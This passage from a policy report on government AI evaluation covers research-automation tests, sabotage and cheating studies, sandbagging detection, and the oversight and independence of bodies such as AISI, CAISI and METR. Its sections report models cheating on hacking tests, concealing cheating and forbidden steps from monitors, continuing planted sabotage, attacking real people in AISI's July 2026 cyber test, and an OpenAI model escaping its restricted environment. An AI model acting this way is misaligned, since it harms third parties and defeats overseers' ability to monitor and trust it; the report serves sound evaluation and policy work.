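METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise places the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Both judgements may well be right, but METR's relied on the developer's own scores because the independent test had not produced a clear result.

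### Six days on an open research question

Kapoor and Narayanan, who favour resilience over limits on research, helped design a test without an automatic score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls it a shadow evaluation. The team, which included six people from AISI, gave AI agents the central questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors, who had spent months on those questions, then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

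One paper, by researchers including two from AISI, is about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other is about how to detect when the data entering a certain type of model no longer resemble its earlier data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had $3,000 to spend on AI processing, separate credits for experiments, and full internet access. Each agent had five days at first, and the researchers added a sixth when both submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer had rated "Weak Reject".

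Both papers failed, the first scoring 2 and the second 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The graders criticised the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and writing so dense that readers could not tell what mattered.

The agents did the engineering well, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 co-authors who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' initial hypotheses were also sensible and resembled the human authors' early ideas.

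The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, and when the first results were weak, they gave up those ideas too quickly and settled for less ambitious ones. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

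Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, in case their setup was to blame. This agent used real-world data, which was an improvement. But it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best idea properly.

The study covered only two research questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team published the reviews, and the logs for one of the two questions, so that others could check them. The scores are so low that bias alone probably does not explain them. The study's age is a bigger limitation, because developers have since released newer models. The team also could not properly test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic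 had restricted its abilities in AI research.

### Judging ideas and designing experiments

Choosing what to work on is another skill without an automatic score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this skill by showing models pairs of AI safety research proposals written by Claude and asking which was better. The answers came from experienced safety researchers, who scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The study kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores clearly differed and whose scorers felt confident.

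The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Another human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those belong to the same set of 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence for one explanation, which is that models comparing two answers to the same question give too much weight to how closely each answer fits the question. Such a model might choose a proposal that fits the question closely over a more important one.

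Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both are at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. The test is too small to rank the models, but these scores suggest that models have not yet gained this skill as their general abilities have improved.

Models appear to be much better at designing experiments once someone has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight new AI research problems and measured how much computing power each needed, running experiments one after another, to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. This October result weakens the claim that models can do only the engineering. It does not directly contradict the six-day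 study, because each *TasteVal* problem was fixed in advance and had a score to aim for.

An automatic score helps an agent a great deal, because the agent can try a hundred methods and keep the best one without knowing why it works. On an open question without such a score, the agent has to decide what evidence would count as an answer, and whether a weak result means that the idea is wrong or that the experiment was poor. Developers can also use automatic scores as rewards in training, so models get more practice at work that can be scored automatically.

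Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might eventually supply a similar reward for open-ended research. In their study, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. It may have recognised bad work, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The results from TASTE are a reason for caution, because a grader's flaws pass easily to the models it helps to train.

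Models are best at the research skills that are easiest to test. A government that relies on automatically scored tasks will therefore tend to overstate how much of a researcher's job a model can do. Kirgis and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores, so these tasks may still predict a model's effect on AI progress quite well.

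### Testing for sabotage

A model that is good at research could use its skill against the people who assigned the work. In tests published in April 2026, AISI looked for such sabotage in four Anthropic models, including early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Each model worked as a research agent in a simulated AI company and had to complete a whole safety research task by itself. The 297 scenarios differed in the purpose and method of the research, and in whether the research threatened the model's continued operation. AI graders and people then checked the records for sabotage.

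AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no case in which a model began to sabotage safety research unprompted. Developers that rely on AI for this research also need models that don't refuse to help with it. Earlier models often refused, but the two newest almost never did.

In a harder version of the test, AISI used another model to write the beginning of a sabotage attempt, including the reasoning behind it, and presented this to the tested model as the record of its own earlier work. The tested model could correct the problem or carry on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued after a record that included such reasoning, its own reasoning did not match the work it presented in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6,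 and AISI does not know why.

The continuation test puts models in a situation that may rarely arise, although one agent could take over another's work at a company that uses many agents. The unprompted test is more direct evidence, but even if every scenario were an independent trial, finding no sabotage in 297 scenarios would be compatible with a true rate of about 1%. At that rate, agents would attempt sabotage about 100 times in 10,000 such tasks.

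All four models could also reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when AISI asked them to, so they might have behaved well because they recognised a test. AISI says the results should be interpreted cautiously.

### Cheating

AISI found in July 2026 that every model it checked for cheating had tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. In these tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within set rules. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines outside the exercise, or probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, which suggests that the details of a model's training affect cheating more than its ability does.

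In one case, AISI set up a task wrongly, so no model could solve it. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt failed and did no damage. Avoiding impossible tasks would help but would not be enough. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in AISI's separate security incident that month, an agent sometimes broke the rules even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

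Evaluators cannot rely on models to report their own cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked about it. They often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and some considered whether an action was cheating and then took it anyway. AISI therefore uses another AI model to check the full record of each run, and its staff review records by hand before publishing a capability result. The AI monitor misses some cases, so the cheating rates it finds are minimums.

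The study of the ten faults was carefully designed so that the agents never saw the test questions and the operating system kept the hidden benchmark out of their reach. Chen and colleagues still found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data that imitated a benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the monitor.

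Evaluators may not have time to check for cheating before a launch. A government that receives a score should therefore also receive the number of cheating attempts and the result under each way of counting them, as METR provided for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Hidden ability and recognised tests

Cheating on a test makes a model look more capable than it is. A model can also sandbag, which means doing badly on purpose, and so hide an ability that would lead its developer to take precautions.

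Models can deliberately underperform on tests when told to. AISI's December 2025 report describes two ways to detect this. A monitor reads the model's answers and reasoning, while a probe, a small trained program, looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. The probes worked well on small models at every level of difficulty, but the monitors got worse as tasks became harder. When AISI tried a larger model on a more complex task, both methods became less accurate.

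AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no model that wrote about underperforming on purpose. This is mildly reassuring, but AISI later found that models often cheat without writing about it. The search is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed, because a model might also underperform on purpose without writing about it.

When a model recognises a test, this probably distorts measurements of its behaviour more than measurements of its skill. A model that knows it is being tested can easily avoid sabotage during the test, but it still cannot solve a problem beyond its ability. AISI says it is working on ways to address this. Making scenarios more realistic is an obvious remedy, but this will be harder with models that are good at spotting small inconsistencies.

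METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a future model behaved much better, METR would worry that training had taught it to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary test before release could not settle whether this had happened, and that evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Budgets that are too small

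A model may score low only because the evaluator stopped the test too early. AISI measured this by varying how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) an agent could use. Agents solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens.

The token limit also changes the time horizon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time. That length was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Long tasks need more tokens than short ones, so a low limit cuts off the tasks that would reveal a model's greatest abilities.

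Newer models also gain more from a large budget, so tests with a low limit miss some of their progress. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, a difference that would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. An official who relied on low-limit tests could therefore misjudge both what models can do now and how soon they will improve.

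Research tests give agents widely varying amounts of time and money. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave agents 12 hours and $10 for AI processing. *EvalResearchBench* (2026), which has agents build tests for other models, gave them three hours and $100 for their own processing, plus another $100 for trying out the tests. Neither set of results can be compared directly with those from a six-day, $3,000 run.

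AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and reports how their scores change. It is also looking for the smallest budget beyond which more spending doesn't help a model complete harder tasks, and for ways to predict results at larger budgets from runs at smaller ones. METR (2026) similarly argues that a measure must account for spending when more spending greatly raises the score.

Extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, as in coding and hacking. On a set of healthcare questions, the models AISI tested soon stopped improving with more computing power. The agents in the six-day study left money unspent, and the researchers doubt that more time would have changed the result. A larger budget is therefore a good way to raise low scores on checkable tasks, but it probably will not fix poor research judgement.

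### Tests that models outgrow

A test stops being useful when the best models solve nearly all of it. METR (2026) reported in February that even its newly expanded set of tasks was close to that point. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so an estimate of a much longer time horizon depends on very few results.

Evaluators can write longer tasks, as METR and its partners did with MirrorCode, in which agents rebuild existing programs. In April 2026 they found that agents could already complete some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. Longer tasks are more expensive to run, however. AISI's figures suggest that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour and billions for one that takes a week.

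Another remedy is to measure efficiency instead of the final score. Once a model matches the best expert, an evaluator can still measure how much less computing power it needs to do so, as Jaffe and Sherburn did. The choice of measure also affects the trend. In their data, final scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration, even though the best model already used computing power much more efficiently than the experts.

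Open research questions are harder to exhaust, but it is hard to find enough of them. For a shadow evaluation with 50 questions, an evaluator would need 50 good unpublished papers and authors with several days free to grade the attempts.

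## Are government evaluators independent, skilled and secure enough?

A good test is of little use if officials can suppress the result, staff can't interpret it, or the test itself harms someone. A public institute has no product to sell, but ministers and presidents can pressure it and usually want their own country's AI companies to succeed. In 2026 the US testing centre, CAISI, came under closer White House control and stopped publishing its results. The same year, its British counterpart, AISI, ran a test in which AI agents acted against real people.

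### White House influence over CAISSI

On 8 November 2026, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The AP's sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The centre is still formally part of the Commerce Department.

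This account fits an earlier Reuters report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story from the news site The Information about a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. All the sources are anonymous, but they include a serving White House official and a senior Commerce official as well as the former officials, so the shift in control seems well established.

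The centre has also lacked steady leadership. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has served as acting director.

The White House official blamed coordination problems. That is plausible, since several agencies now want to examine the same models and a company could easily receive conflicting requests. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, but pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and the risk report the president had commissioned from his science advisers.

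Some people outside government welcome the change because it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Institute for Progress had recommended a direct line from the centre to a senior White House or cabinet official. But an evaluator can brief the president without being managed by the president's staff. Critics fear that officials could soften or withhold findings to please the technology industry. Neither report gives an example of an altered finding, but staff who had seen a director lose his job within days might become more cautious even if officials never altered their findings.

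### Unpublished results and an unpublished framework

Outsiders would struggle to notice such caution, because the centre has stopped publishing its research. The limits on its public reports reportedly began in June 2026. In August, members of Congress began asking why reports on the safety of certain AI systems had suddenly stopped. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one company that submits models to the centre did not want it weakened.

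One exception is the two institutes' July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which is on the AI Security Institute's list of publications. The administration had no political reason to hide a result that favoured American models, though one report is not enough to prove a motive. If the centre published only results like this, the public would learn about the weaknesses of foreign models but very little about those of American ones.

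The White House has also kept its framework for vetting frontier models secret. The June executive order gave officials 60 days to write it. According to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, officials went through a draft on 4 August with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and planned to share the details only with companies that might take part. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, described the text as finished, but Forlini could not establish whether it was.

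Forlini also found no clear reason for the secrecy. The reason may be national security or a wish to avoid comments from outside experts. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology.

The government's actions in June strengthen his objection. It used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market, then worked with the company on security before the models became available again. Without seeing the criteria, competitors cannot tell whether they would receive the same treatment, and voters cannot tell whether a company on good terms with the president would get an easier review.

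### AISI's ties to ministers

AISI has published more than its American counterpart, but it isn't independent in law either. It is part of a government department, and ministers decide its budget. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also an AI adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This gave AISI's findings a quick route to the prime minister, but having the same person help run the tests and advise on policy makes it harder for outsiders to separate the evidence from the government's preferences.

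AISI has not always named the models it tests. Raconteur, a British business magazine, reported that the institute had tested 22 anonymised models with 1.8 million attempts to get round their safeguards or make them carry out illicit tasks, and had found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Every model had weaknesses, but businesses choosing between products could not tell from the results which was worst. At that time AISI had published only two detailed evaluations of named models. It has since named the models in many of its reports, including some whose findings embarrassed the models' developers.

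### Staff, money and the pull of the companies

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has hired technical staff unusually fast for a government body. Its chair wrote in May 2024 that the responsible department had only one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. AISI reported that it had more than 30 technical researchers by the time he wrote, and it now has more than 100 technical staff. By December 2025 it had tested over 30 of the most advanced models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical people into government even though it pays less than the private sector.

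CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to the Associated Press. That would put AISI's budget at about $80 million, so the $84 million that the Institute for Progress proposed for CAISI would only slightly exceed it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to put an average of at least $200 million a year into evaluation capacity, at least 20 times CAISI's allocation.

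Computing power is a large part of the difference. For a single investigation like METR and Redwood Research's at OpenAI, computing power alone would cost 4% of CAISSI's annual funding. The centre could ask companies to provide it for free, but it would then depend on the companies it examines.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million transcripts in the summer of 2026, after finding that Claude models had broken into real systems during cyber tests. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. A person who spent one minute on each would need more than 70 working years. The search found four serious incidents, so a public evaluator that read a random sample would almost certainly have missed them. It would do better to check Anthropic's search method, for example by planting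 fake incidents in the records and counting how many the search caught.

Money also doesn't guarantee the right skills. AISI has shown its skill mostly in hacking tests. But judging how far a company has automated its research requires people who know how such research is done, and most of them work for AI companies.

Hiring from the companies is therefore hard to avoid, and AISI did so early, recruiting leaders from DeepMind and Oxford by February 2024. A former employee knows which records a company keeps and which of its excuses are weak, but may also have friends there, own shares in it or hope to return at a higher salary. A long ban on returning to industry would protect the institute's independence but put off recruits who have already accepted lower pay. A narrower rule seems wiser. Staff could sell their shares when they join, stay off evaluations of a former employer for a fixed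 period, and stop working on a company's models as soon as they discuss a job with it.

Staff turnover is also a problem at CAISI. Evaluators learn a company's systems over several rounds of testing, and a replacement has to start learning them from scratch while dealing with the company's engineers, who know far more about the model.

Even a well-staffed institute can fall behind the technology. Leung told reporters that the speed of the technology compared with that of governments and similar institutions kept her up at night. Two months later, AISI found that one of its safety judgements was out of date.

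### AISI's incident of July 2026

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a system it was using for a cyber test. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it was acting against real people and organisations on the internet. They declared a security incident and cut internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had also stopped every run of the test and isolated the machines involved.

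The agents' task was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI ran the task 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the limits of the test and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports how many of the runs involved Anthropic's own model.

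| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs. That figure is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led agents to believe that they could not solve the task within its limits.

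AISI had deliberately given the agents the open internet access that a human attacker would have and switched off the developers' filters, as was standard in its cyber tests. The agents therefore did not escape from their test environment. AISI also had not told them what they must not do online, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out in its account of the institute's technical report.

AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but this was partly luck. In the most serious case, a person outside the institute recognised malicious code and rejected it. AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

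AISI responded quickly once it was alerted, but the alert came late. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, so AISI may have missed it for as long as three days. It was caught by general security monitoring, as AISI had no monitor on the test itself. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It had already seen that agents could find out more than its staff intended. In April it reported that an agent in a closed test environment had worked out AISI's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline.

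AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. By then it had contacted the affected parties, and it announced plans for an independent review by METR. Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' tools. This is hard to believe of AISI, since it sells no models and describes its own mistakes at length in the report.

Private evaluators have made comparable errors. All four incidents in Anthropic's records happened in tests built by one outside partner, which had told Claude it had no internet access when a misconfiguration had given it access. One dated from January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the evaluation company Irregular, describes an exercise whose fictional company name matched a real internet domain. AISI's three days compare well with Anthropic's seven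 months, so handing dangerous tests to private firms would not by itself make the tests safer.

### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had made three changes, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It tightened control of internet access, which staff must now justify for each test. It added real-time monitoring that can block an action that goes too far. It also reconsidered how it designs tests and their environments, assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its limits, and planned extra checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume.

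The pause lasted about two months, longer than the most thorough tests AISI described in 2024. A second mistake of this kind could therefore leave the government without its own evidence on a new model's riskiest abilities, which is a strong practical reason to fund security in advance.

AISI also recreated the test in a simulation to investigate why the agents had behaved as they did (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often concluded, for unsound reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

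Evaluators sometimes discount bad behaviour when a model has written that it thinks it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway, because the model's belief may be little more than an excuse. AISI (2026) concluded in its summary of the investigation that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The institute had by then built a related test, and on 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

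The incident is weaker evidence about the protection of company secrets, because no agent attacked AISI's own systems or escaped into them. But an institute that examined automated research in depth would hold descriptions of unpublished methods, which foreign spies would want. A thief who copied them might be harder to notice than an agent contacting strangers.

### Independence in law and publication by default

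Parliament or Congress could protect an evaluator by establishing it in law. In August 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A law that only required companies to submit their models for testing would not make AISI independent, because ministers could still decide what it published.

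The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces Britain's official economic forecasts, is a better model. The Treasury funds it, but a 2011 Act gives it complete discretion over how it works, and a committee of MPs can veto the choice of its chair. A similar law for AISI could protect its choice of tests, its conclusions and its director, and ministers would still decide how to respond to the results.

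Legal protection against dismissal might be weaker in the United States. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let the president remove the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau only for specified reasons. A court might treat CAISI differently because it has no power over companies, but Congress would be unwise to rely on job security alone to protect its independence.

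A duty to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days of a model's launch would be simpler and probably more useful. The centre could withhold part of a summary only if a named official gave a written reason. Congress would then notice a missing report at once. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles, analyse the data and share it with the public. An AI evaluator has more to keep secret, since a detailed account of a hacking test could help criminals, but it could withhold the questions and still publish what it tested, the conditions and the overall result.

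Publishing evaluations by default works best where the law also requires companies to give evaluators access, since a company that expected a bad report could otherwise withhold its model. A model used only inside the company has no launch to prompt publication, so the duty to publish would need another trigger, such as the end of the evaluation.

### Evaluators with different paymasters

A government can silence its own institute more easily than it can silence several evaluators that answer to different people. METR is a private organisation, AISI answers to British ministers, and CAISI answers to the US administration. If all three examined the same evidence and one reached a much milder conclusion, the other two could ask why.

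Anthropic's incidents show how a second evaluator can help even before it starts work. The company's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed others in which Claude had also had internet access. Anthropic found those transcripts, and the fourth incident among them, while assembling records to share with METR.

A wider group of public evaluators already exists. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of an international network, including the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, and announces the network's first guidance on good practice. Their governments have different interests, so they are less likely to all suppress the same result. But few members have early access to American models, and the White House showed in September that it could interrupt even Britain's access. Several also use AISI's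 testing software, so a fault in it could cause the same error in all their results.

More evaluators mean more copies of sensitive material and more work for the company's engineers. Two or three evaluators with full access would be more useful than ten with limited access. At least one should be able to publish without permission from either the company or the government that hosts it.

### Secure testing sites

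Evaluators need deep access to find serious problems, but that access also makes a mistake or a theft more damaging. A paper from RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, matches types of access to the risks they create and suggests ways to reduce those risks. It drew on 39 experts, some from frontier companies. Australia's government has issued its own guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

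Governments could share a few well-guarded sites instead of asking every evaluator to build one. Each site would keep dangerous tests off the open internet, monitor agents as they work and let visiting evaluators read company records without taking copies. CAISSI could hardly afford one on its budget of $10 million a year. Results might also be less realistic, because an agent that detects the lack of internet access may infer that it is being tested.

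A sealed site for testing AI research ability would have to keep its own copies of the public software and data that research agents use, and update them often. Evaluators could then let an agent work for days without giving it a way to reach a real person.

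## When should evaluation happen, and what should follow from a bad result?

Governments mostly test models shortly before their public release. For AI research automation this is often too late, because a developer can use a new model to help build its successor as soon as training ends. The model may do months of research before it launches, and some models never launch. Evaluators would learn more if they started testing a model when the company's own researchers started using it. Earlier testing would still leave open what to do about a bad result, which at present the company nearly always decides.

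### Models that may never reach the public

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models are difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

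The sources are anonymous and mostly describe staff opinion, not test results. But the companies' replies are consistent with these accounts. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently. Customers might then reach them only through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics. This could reduce misuse by the public, but it would also eliminate the public releases that prompt most government testing. Officials could end up testing a company's second-best models while the company used its best ones for the research. A testing agreement would have to specify whether a product that runs on an otherwise secret model counts as a release.

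Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI has learned the same from experience. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, the company's agents also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case, a model built to work alone for very long periods. When a limited group of staff began using it, it misbehaved in ways the company's earlier tests had not caught. In one task, its user had told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but entrants to the public benchmark it was working on were asked to publish theirs. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and published the results. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on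 the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access.

### Five times to evaluate

Before a training run, evaluators can examine the company's security, its monitoring plans, and the tasks and rewards it intends to use. The new model doesn't exist yet, but they can test the previous one, which will help build it. A government has the most influence at this stage because the company has not yet paid for the run. It also has the least evidence, since even developers misjudge what their models will be able to do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that no monitor was running on the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated it.

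During training, evaluators can test saved versions of the model and check whether anyone is monitoring its behavior. Since August 2026, OpenAI has required a new kind of monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small programs check the model's internal activity for signs of trouble at every token, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required, so a ten-week run would take about twelve weeks on the same chips. A company in close competition will be tempted to save those two weeks by turning the monitors off, which is a good reason for an outsider to check that they stay on.

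OpenAI has since proposed a further check at this stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI.

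For research automation, the most important time to test a model is before internal use, because internal use is when the model starts to affect its successor. Companies have not consistently tested models this early. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, one company reported finishing its outside safety tests only after broad internal deployment. Another reported completing only the outside tests for hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) before such deployment.

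A waiting period would give evaluators time for these tests. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Under AISI's 2024 timetable, 14 days is enough for automated tests and a report on them, but not for the specialist work that should follow a worrying score. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would cover all three of AISI's levels of testing. An agreement or law would also have to give evaluators access to the model, since a waiting period alone does not.

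Tests before release are still useful for finding out what criminals could do with a model, and companies that want to launch have a reason to cooperate. But for research automation, these tests mostly show what the model could already have been doing for months.

The fifth option is to evaluate continuously. A single test before internal use is not enough, because the worst behaviour of OpenAI's long-running model appeared only in real work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, therefore separates the safeguards for each stage: restricted environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse after release. Continuous evaluation needs more staff and deeper access than the other options, and there are too few skilled evaluators to do it everywhere.

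A sensible compromise would be to evaluate a model fully before researchers start using it, monitor it afterward, and evaluate it again whenever agents gain an important permission, such as the right to start large training runs. AISI and CAISI could ask for this by changing one date in their memorandums, from a model's launch to its first use in research. The companies would have to tell them the date of first use.

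### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI has published two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. The first, "High", appears in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and applies when a model's effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. A model at this level requires strong security controls, mainly to prevent theft.

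The second threshold, "Critical", requires either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or a full generation of improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of this speed is a step as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in four weeks. At this threshold, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

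The requirements for a model rated High in self-improvement are oddly light. If a model is rated High in hacking ability, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The framework lists no such requirement for a model rated High only in self-improvement, even though a model that is good at research is the kind a company will use this way. This may matter little in practice, because OpenAI already rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for hacking, and later frontier models will probably reach that level too.

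OpenAI judged in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol was below High for self-improvement. That judgment is hard to reconcile with an employee's account of how far the company had automated the training of its experimental models. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) also cites an OpenAI figure that agents' working days per researcher rose elevenfold over five months of 2026, though the starting level may have been low. The definition of High leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion because it refers to a mid-career engineer, and people can disagree about how good such an engineer is.

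*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes three criticisms of the Critical threshold. First, it comes too late, because at five times the normal pace, about three years of progress could accumulate in seven months, before OpenAI had to act. Second, OpenAI certifies its own result. In the system card for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked danger that no outside evaluator had assessed. Third, nobody has defined a generation of improvement or "several months".

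These criticisms are fair, but evaluators would need much longer test tasks before they could enforce the proposed replacement. That rule would stop development when an independent body found that a model's 50% time horizon on METR's tests had passed two months. Two months is more than 300 working hours, and METR already struggles to measure much shorter horizons.

Anthropic sets its threshold at a twofold speed-up and OpenAI at a fivefold one. The lower threshold gives a warning earlier, before the speed-up becomes much more alarming, but it requires more precise measurement because a twofold speed-up is much harder to recognise.

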